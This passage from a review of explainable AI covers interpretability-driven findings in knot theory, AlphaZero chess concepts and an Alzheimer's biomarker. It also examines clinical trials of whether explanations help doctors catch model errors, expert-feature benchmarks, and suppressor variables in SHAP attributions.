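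*KAN* also tried to automate the next step by converting its networks into formulas. One formula was right for 84.0% of knots and agreed almost perfectly with the slope, but it was a long expression of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. The program produced something resembling the slope only after the researchers told it to look for a fraction. The mathematicians' version is shorter, and it also describes a direction on the tube around the knot. The proof uses that direction to build its surface.

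Choosing what to predict also took expertise. *KAN* treated the signature as just one of 18 measurements and looked for any relation among them. Its 200 networks produced three groups of related quantities, all of which mathematicians already knew about.

### A case with too many inputs to search

Davis was more impressed by the project's other result, which concerns permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians can describe the relation between two permutations with a large graph or a short polynomial. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the graph determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs had more than 360,000 nodes, so nobody could plot every feature or try every combination.

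Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph and used gradients to select the most influential nodes. Certain edges appeared among these nodes more often than expected, although the network had never received the labels that distinguish them. This led the mathematicians to a new way of dividing the graph, and they proved that one such division yields the polynomial. They also conjectured that every such division yields it, which would settle the original problem for these permutations, and checked the conjecture on about three million graphs. Davis accepted that other statistical methods would not have worked as well here, but questioned how widely the approach would apply.

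Williamson, one of the mathematicians involved, was also cautious. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), he writes that getting from a trained network to human understanding is notoriously difficult, and that simple gradients are reportedly very brittle in real-world applications. He hopes to see more examples of gradients leading to theorems, but the only two he describes come from this project.

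AI systems can now prove theorems themselves. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Marc Lackenby, a co-author of the knot theorem, used such a system to resolve an open question in group theory. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) covers OpenAI's disproof of a major conjecture in topology, with a computer-checked proof of the central result. Mathematicians can therefore gain new knowledge from AI without training a predictive model and explaining it.

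## Chess: teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The knot theorists had about a dozen measurements and needed to know which ones to combine, so a list of important inputs helped them. Such a list would help a chess player much less, because the main inputs to a chess program are the positions of the pieces, and a strong player already looks at all of them. The player may lack an idea of what to do with them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas inside the neural network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

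### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, looking furthest along the promising ones, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. During training, AlphaZero played against itself and adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network then improved the next searches. AlphaZero eventually played far better than any human.

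*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many familiar chess concepts can be read accurately from the network's internal values, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in a network's deeper layers, where it does its most advanced processing. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

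### A concept as a direction

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, z, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

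To find concepts that nobody had labelled, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. For any position, it produces a line of play that it rates best and others that it rates lower. If some idea lies behind the best line, the score for that idea should be higher along that line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for the weights that

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

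where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. (The inequality needs a small margin in practice, or setting every weight to zero would satisfy it.) Suppose a layer had only two activations, which were (3, 1) and then (5, 2) along the better line, and (2, 4) and then (3, 1) along the worse one. The weights (1, 0) would pass, because 3 exceeds 2 and 5 exceeds 3. The weights (0, 1) would fail at the first step. Minimising the total size of the weights keeps most of them at zero, so that the direction contains little besides the idea. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

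The method assumes that the network stores ideas as directions, so it will miss any idea stored in a more complicated way. There is some evidence that the directions affect AlphaZero's play. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that strengthening a concept's direction inside the network changed the moves AlphaZero chose.

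### Choosing what to teach

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues had tried to favour advanced ideas by starting from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version's Elo rating was 75 points higher, enough to win about 61% of the available points in games against the weaker one. The researchers then applied two filters.

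The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights separate AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

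The second filter tested whether the concept was absent from human play. Schut and colleagues passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number k of directions from each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

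They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score is a useful screen, but it only measures what people have played. A grandmaster may understand an idea and reject it as too risky in a tournament. The score also describes human games in terms of AlphaZero's activations, which may represent some human ideas poorly.

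### The test on four grandmasters

Each of the four players held or had held a world championship title. The researchers assigned each player three or four concepts that no other player received. The players first solved four puzzles per concept unaided. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without being scored. Finally, they solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages, and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

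| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Every player improved, though five of the 11 extra correct answers came from the player who had started at zero. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

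The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three times its standard error. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which does not fit those counts and would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The evidence against chance is weaker than their figure implies, and weaker still because concepts taught to the same player are not fully independent. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

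### Learning a concept or getting used to AlphaZero

A larger sample would not show what the players had learned. After studying a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might expect the next answer to be a quiet, strange-looking move and search for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. Their argument is reasonable, but the players had missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so they could still have improved a lot by adjusting their expectations.

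Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no control group. A control is especially important here because anyone with a strong chess engine can already study its preferred lines. The new method adds the grouping of positions by concept. To test whether the grouping helped, the researchers could have given some players the same number of AlphaZero's solutions from unrelated positions. They could also have tested each player on the concepts taught to the others. Even the AI students trained on one concept also improved on random positions, so part of what they learned was general.

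*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment that taught two basic chess tactics to ordinary players online. After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the right one. One group also saw a useful explanation, such as that the move attacks the king and rook at once, while a second saw an empty one, such as that the move is the most advantageous, and a third saw none. On the later test, average scores for speed and accuracy were 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. The useful explanations beat the empty ones, but their lead over no explanation was not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends on which control group is used. Participants' ratings of the explanations and of the program did not differ reliably between the groups. Praise from the grandmasters, who called AlphaZero's ideas "clever"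 and "very nice", is therefore weak evidence that they learned those ideas.

The test also measured the players' agreement with AlphaZero soon after the lesson, not whether they still recognised the ideas months later or won more games.

### What a heat map of the chessboard leaves out

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) had already applied feature attribution to chess. The method removes each piece in turn and recalculates how a chess engine rates the available moves. A piece gets a high score if removing it lowers the rating of the chosen move relative to the others, but barely changes how the other moves compare with each other. A queen that is useful whatever the player does gets a low score, because removing it lowers the rating of every move about equally.

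Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 fairly strong club players. The players solved 57% without a map and 72% with the new one, but only 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. Maps can therefore help or hurt, depending on their quality. However, the maps explained the engine's chosen move, which in a puzzle is normally the answer, so a good map worked as a hint. The study did not test whether players who had used the maps did better afterwards without them.

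Such a heat map could highlight a pawn or a king, but not a plan to create a weakness, as one of the grandmasters' puzzles shows. The player wanted to put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses.

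AlphaZero's line of play does show the plan, and a set of prototypes may show what several plans have in common. This is the main advantage of teaching by example over listing inputs. The disadvantage is that the common element can go unstated. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but acknowledge that their description may not capture it fully and that it is not obvious what unites the examples. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and could have done so without grasping any single idea.

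### The argument that some knowledge is too complex to convey

*Machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most attempts to explain models are essentially pointless. People turn to machine learning when a problem is too hard for the human mind, so the problems best suited to it are often the least likely to have an explanation a human can follow.

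The essay compares such models with physics. Someone who asks why physicists believe in the Higgs boson can get a slogan that explains nothing, or spend six to 20 years learning the theory and the statistics. Physicists understand the answer after half a lifetime of training, and everyone else trusts them because physics produces things that work. Similarly, a model might use hundreds of billions of parameters to set one customer's maximum loan at $14,200. No single fact decides the figure, and small changes in several facts might alter it completely. A person could perhaps learn to follow the calculation after decades of study, but could then explain it only to others with the same training. Few people would make that effort to understand a loan limit. Work on explanations also takes time and computing power that could have made the model more accurate.

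The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly claims that advanced AI will be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately and that people will not understand some of the explanations it can give. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with the models but thinks this matters less than it seems, partly because even an incorrect explanation can be useful.

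The argument is strong against anyone who expects a short, complete account of a large model, but weaker as a claim about what the model has learned, because a complicated model may have found a simple pattern. For example, one short formula made predictions about knots as well as DeepMind's network did. We cannot tell from the number of parameters alone whether a loan model is more like the knot network or like physics.

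If the grandmasters' gains reflect real learning, the chess study shows that people can learn part of what a model knows from four worked examples per concept, without following the whole calculation. It does not answer the point about training, because the grandmasters had already spent most of their lives on chess, much as the essay's physicists had on physics. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected that only the best players could learn these ideas. The researchers had also filtered out every concept that another network could not readily learn. Even then, the players missed more than half of the final puzzles. The study leaves open how much of AlphaZero's knowledge the best players could learn, and whether anyone else could learn any of it.

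### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

A chess player can use an idea that nobody can put into words, and an engine can check the resulting move. But medical researchers usually need a named quantity that other laboratories can measure. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes trying to extract such a quantity from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease.

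The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters, on DNA sequences, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and on records of methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. It added a classifier and trained it on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

Goodfire tested what simple formulas could predict from the model's activations, and found that the activations contained both the methylation and the length of each fragment. This did not show which of the two the classifier used, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few recognisable components, and used gradients to find which components drove the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly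 with fragment length.

This method still uses attribution, but applies it to components inside the model instead of to the inputs. Length is a property of a whole fragment, so someone looking at a map of important letters in the DNA sequence would have had to guess that length mattered, much as ophthalmologists had to guess what mattered in a heat map of the retina. The result surprised Goodfire because earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's from this kind of DNA had concentrated on methylation, although cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours.

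Goodfire also tested the idea without Pleiades. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions and kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were most consistently useful in the original group. It fitted a logistic regression to those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It did the same with measures of methylation and of which cells the fragments came from.

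| Measurements used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance in a real test on outside data, but the intervals in the table are too wide to establish that it is a better signal than methylation. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

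Reading the model's internals also doesn't solve the problem of confounding. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or only something associated with it. The separate study partly guards against quirks in how the first group's blood was collected, but less against the effects of a drug or another illness that is common among Alzheimer's patients everywhere. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page promoting the company's work, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company also describes it as an "early proof-of-concept", which fits the evidence better. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. Other laboratories can run their own tests without access to Pleiades, because they can measure fragment length directly.

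## Doctors shown explanations: whether they catch a model's mistakes

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves to learn from them. A doctor using a diagnostic model usually wants only to decide whether to believe its diagnosis of one patient. People often defend explanations by arguing that an expert who sees the reasons for a model's advice can accept good advice and reject bad advice.

Average accuracy is a poor test of this claim. When a model advises someone on a yes-or-no question, the person's accuracy is

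p·a + (1 − p)·r,

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is how often the person accepts right advice, and r is how often the person rejects wrong advice. An explanation that merely made people more trusting would raise a and lower r. Since most models are right most of the time, average accuracy would go up even though people caught fewer mistakes.

### Small average gains and large errors

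Recent reviews find no consistent benefit from explanations on average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, counted 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI system. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones.

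The effects also tend to be small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its 51 studies. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Explanations helped more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), raising the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them did worse with explanations and 34 did better.

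Wrong advice can do much more harm than these gains would offset. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

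*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct. In the paper's own pilot experiment, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they gave these lower trust ratings on average. Doctors' trust ratings alone may therefore not show whether they follow a model's advice.

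### Heat maps beside a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

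Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Each then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
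| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the models were biased, heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the clinicians' lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study does not rule out that heat maps help against bias. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

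*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, describes a model that the researchers trained to predict a patient's age but presented as a detector of pneumonia. The model relied on bone density, which falls with age, so its heat map showed the problem by highlighting bones outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

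To benefit from that map, a clinician had to work out that the model was using bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the score was therefore not about infection. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The clinicians also had little reason to be suspicious, because laboratory tests have found that heat maps often highlight whatever stands out in an image. A bright patch in the wrong place does not necessarily mean that the prediction is wrong.

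The students who noticed that a wolf detector was using snow had an easier task than Jabbour's clinicians, who were trying to diagnose a patient rather than answer researchers' questions about a classifier. The University of Michigan article notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical software to make its logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour's experiment suggests that clinicians need more than access to a model's logic to notice when the model is wrong.

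### A trial during real operations

The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew that no patient depended on their answers, as did participants in most such experiments, including the test of Prescience on recorded operations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for six simulated patients with sepsis, while a researcher played the nurse. Simulations let researchers give doctors dangerous advice without putting patients at risk, but doctors may behave differently at work.

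A trial at Washington University in St. Louis tested explained predictions on patients during surgery. Anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists in a remote support centre reviewed each patient's records and rated the risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days. The researchers randomised the reviews so that clinicians saw the models' output for about half of the patients. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that gave a probability for each complication and listed the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values.

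The results, in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), cover 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians.

| AUC | Without models | With models | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

Neither improvement was statistically significant, but the trial's conclusion that the models did not improve clinicians' performance is a little too firm. Both intervals extend beyond 0.07, which the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The estimate for death is especially imprecise because only 98 patients died.

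The clinicians' ratings agreed more closely with the models' when they could see them, so they did not simply ignore the models. For kidney injury, agreement (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 when they could see the models' ratings and 0.54 when they could not. On earlier patients, the models had an AUC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury, so agreeing with them more should have helped a good deal. Perhaps the models did less well on the new patients. The clinicians also had to choose from five levels of risk, which discards some of the detail in a probability.

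Both gains were much smaller than anaesthetists' gains with Prescience. The outcomes differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the St. Louis trial gives reason to doubt that such gains would occur in ordinary work. The trial cannot isolate the effect of the Shapley values, because no group saw the probabilities alone. Fritz and colleagues chose to compare the display with no model because that was closer to current practice.

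### Inspectors and radiologists who did better

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments that isolated their effect. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to see a model's score either alone or with a heat map. Julian Senoner had also led the study at the chip factory in Lenzburg.

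In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on abnormal ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
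|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heat maps, the workers found about three more of the 28 defective boards without taking longer. Most of them also outperformed the model, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6%.

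The radiologists also became more accurate, but not by catching more of the model's mistakes. The model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so p is 0.9, and the formula gives

score only: 0.9 × 72.4% + 0.1 × 57.7% ≈ 71%,

heat map: 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 50.8% ≈ 79%.

With the heat maps, radiologists gave about four more correct answers per 50 X-rays. They accepted more of the model's correct predictions, almost all of them on X-rays without a lesion. They therefore raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. Fewer false alarms help patients, since a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan, but people who call explanations a safeguard expect them to help doctors catch the model's mistakes.

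Neither experiment provides much evidence about catching mistakes, because the models made so few. The published accuracies imply that the factory's model was also wrong on only five images. The radiologists' lower rate of overruling amounts to a difference of a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the workers' higher rate to a difference of half a circuit board per worker.

Heat maps helped less in Jabbour's study, adding only 1.5 points to the benefit of a sound model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that those clinicians may have trusted all the advice less because they also saw biased models. That could explain the smaller gain with sound models, but not why the clinicians kept following the biased ones.

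A more important difference may be how easily people could check the advice. The factory's heat map marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board. Someone who spends five seconds on an image gains a lot from knowing where to look, and can then see whether a component is missing. But a highlighted patch over a lung doesn't show a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. The workers gained 7.7 points from the heat maps, and people recruited online with no factory experience gained nearly as much, 6.3 points. This suggests that the maps mostly helped people search and that checking them took little expertise.

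*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this account with a reanalysis of two older experiments. Explanations helped people recognise deceptive texts, which most people do poorly. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people weren't already using.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also tested directly whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, by showing participants a prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the AI was wrong, participants were right in 33.67% of cases, both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

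### The false-reassurance argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had predicted this kind of difficulty in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that explanations offer false reassurance about individual patients. A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray affected the model's output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a meaningless texture. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for, so a map can seem sensible even when the model relied on something irrelevant.

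Like Rudin, Ghassemi and her co-authors also objected that an explanation is only an approximation and may be wrong for a particular patient. They accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour over many patients. For decisions about one patient, they recommended relying on thorough testing of the model, much as doctors prescribe drugs that have passed trials even when nobody knows exactly how they work.

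The experiments support part of this argument. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians against biased models. But if the heat maps had reassured people who would otherwise have been suspicious, we would expect them to have made matters worse, and they did not. The radiologists overruled fewer errors when they had heat maps, which fits the argument better, though this result comes from very few images.

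The risk that an explanation will lead doctors to trust a model's mistake probably depends on how the explanation is presented. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Of 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 did better than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who saw neutral explanations, and lower in the two groups given explanations designed to vary in persuasiveness.

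One argument for explanations is that they expose faults that can't be seen in accuracy figures. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. If the pattern of visits changed, the predictions could become wrong, and doctors might act too late or treat patients unnecessarily. The example is persuasive, but people found the fault by examining the model as a whole, a use that Ghassemi and her co-authors endorsed.

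Tests on patient records would have confirmed the pattern linking asthma to low risk, so testing cannot replace looking inside a model. Still, the Pittsburgh team found the pattern by reading a general rule before anyone used the system. A doctor looking at one asthmatic's prediction would have been much less likely to realize that the low predicted risk reflected good treatment.

Explanations did help in individual cases at the Siemens factory, which limits the argument more than it refutes it. When an explanation points to something a person can check directly, such as a missing component, it doesn't matter much whether it matches the model's reasoning.

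### Whether explanations use the features experts use

A doctor can check a reason more easily if it concerns something doctors recognise, such as an organ or a symptom. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures how well automatically chosen features match ones that experts recognise. FIX stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts", and its six datasets come from medicine, psychology and cosmology. Specialists in each field helped define what makes a group of pixels, words or measurements meaningful.

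In medical images, a good group covers one anatomical structure and nothing else. For a group g and a structure s, the score is

(area in both g and s) / (area in g or s or both),

using whichever structure gives the highest value. A group that covers half of the liver and nothing else scores 0.5. Each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, and the image's score is the average over all its pixels.

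Jin and colleagues tested common ways of forming groups, not SHAP or LIME themselves. But an image explanation can't be clearer than the regions it highlights, and LIME uses patches like those in the third row of the table.

| Way of grouping pixels | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Patches of similar pixels (Quickshift) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
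| General-purpose segmentation network (SAM) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

No method scored close to 1, and Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods match expert knowledge poorly. The low scores for patches support this, but the exact numbers should be read with caution. Treating the whole image as one group explains nothing, yet it scored higher than any other method on the surgical images. Its score is just the share of the image that the largest structure fills, which must average about 46%. The structures in the X-rays also came from another network, not from radiologists.

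Language models can give their reasons in words rather than pixels. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to such explanations. An evaluating model splits an explanation into claims and compares each with a set of criteria. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid decline more likely. A claim gets 1 for fully matching a criterion, 0.5 for partly matching one, and 0 if it matches none or has no basis in the patient's data. An explanation with two full matches, one partial match and one invented fact would score 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

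Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best average score for explanations of sepsis predictions was 0.56, compared with 0.92 for explanations of the emotion identified in an online comment. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently raise the scores. The scores were also not consistently related to accuracy, so a doctor could not take an expert-sounding explanation as a sign that the prediction was right.

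An explanation can also resemble an expert's without reflecting how the model reached its prediction. A language model could reach a prediction one way, give textbook reasons for it, and still score well. A network that had learned something experts didn't know, like the one that could predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, would score badly even if its explanation were correct. Explanations that match experts' features are easier to check, but scoring them on that match favours what experts already know.

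### Safeguards that do not rely on explanations

If explanations don't reliably help people reject wrong advice, a hospital can instead change when people see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers compared this method with explained AI advice in 16 sets of experimental conditions, covering 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16.

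The method did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so were little use as tiebreakers. It also needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, but it records what the first person thought before the AI could influence them. For example, an anaesthetist who has heard a patient wheezing would give an opinion based on that, and a colleague would give a second opinion if the model disagreed.

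Another option is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss an illness. The study used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, with some errors added to make the test more realistic. A hospital would not know the diagnoses in advance, so it would need another way to identify the predictions likely to be wrong.

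## Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation can still mislead

Many of the misleading explanations in the earlier cases came from defects, such as an unrecorded confounder or a heat-map method that responds mainly to edges. Better data, more accurate models and more faithful explanations would remove some of these errors. But even if a model is always right and an explanation describes the model's computation exactly, a reader can still draw false conclusions from the two together.

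### A feature that cancels noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with models that have only two inputs. An equivalent example in Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, has simpler arithmetic, and fits a use they mention, the detection of epilepsy. Suppose one electrode sits over the part of the brain where seizures occur and picks up the seizure signal plus electrical noise. A reference electrode elsewhere picks up only the noise. Let y be +1 during a seizure and −1 otherwise, with both equally common. Then

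main electrode = y + noise,

reference electrode = noise,

and a model that subtracts the reference reading from the main reading gives y every time.

When y = 1 and the noise is 3, the main electrode reads 4, the reference electrode reads 3, and the model outputs 4 − 3 = 1. Both readings average zero over all recordings, so the marginal SHAP values are 4 for the main electrode and −3 for the reference electrode. If the noise were 30, the SHAP values would be 31 and −30. Yet the reference reading has no relation to seizures, so someone who knew only that reading would still put the chance of a seizure at one half.

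Statisticians call the reference reading a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will compare a patient's blood pressure with the normal level for their age, so age will receive an attribution.

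Conditional SHAP values do not avoid the problem. If the noise in the electrode example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, someone who knows only that the main electrode reads 4 should expect y to be about 0.42. Conditional SHAP credits each electrode with the change in the expected value of y when its reading becomes known, averaged over the two orders in which the readings can be revealed. This gives 0.71 to the main electrode and 0.29 to the reference electrode, so the suppressor's share is smaller than before and now positive. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many popular methods on a small problem of this kind and found that most gave the suppressor a non-zero attribution.

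Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example that a reader could mistake for a medical discovery. Patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and their glucose readings follow the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + random error,

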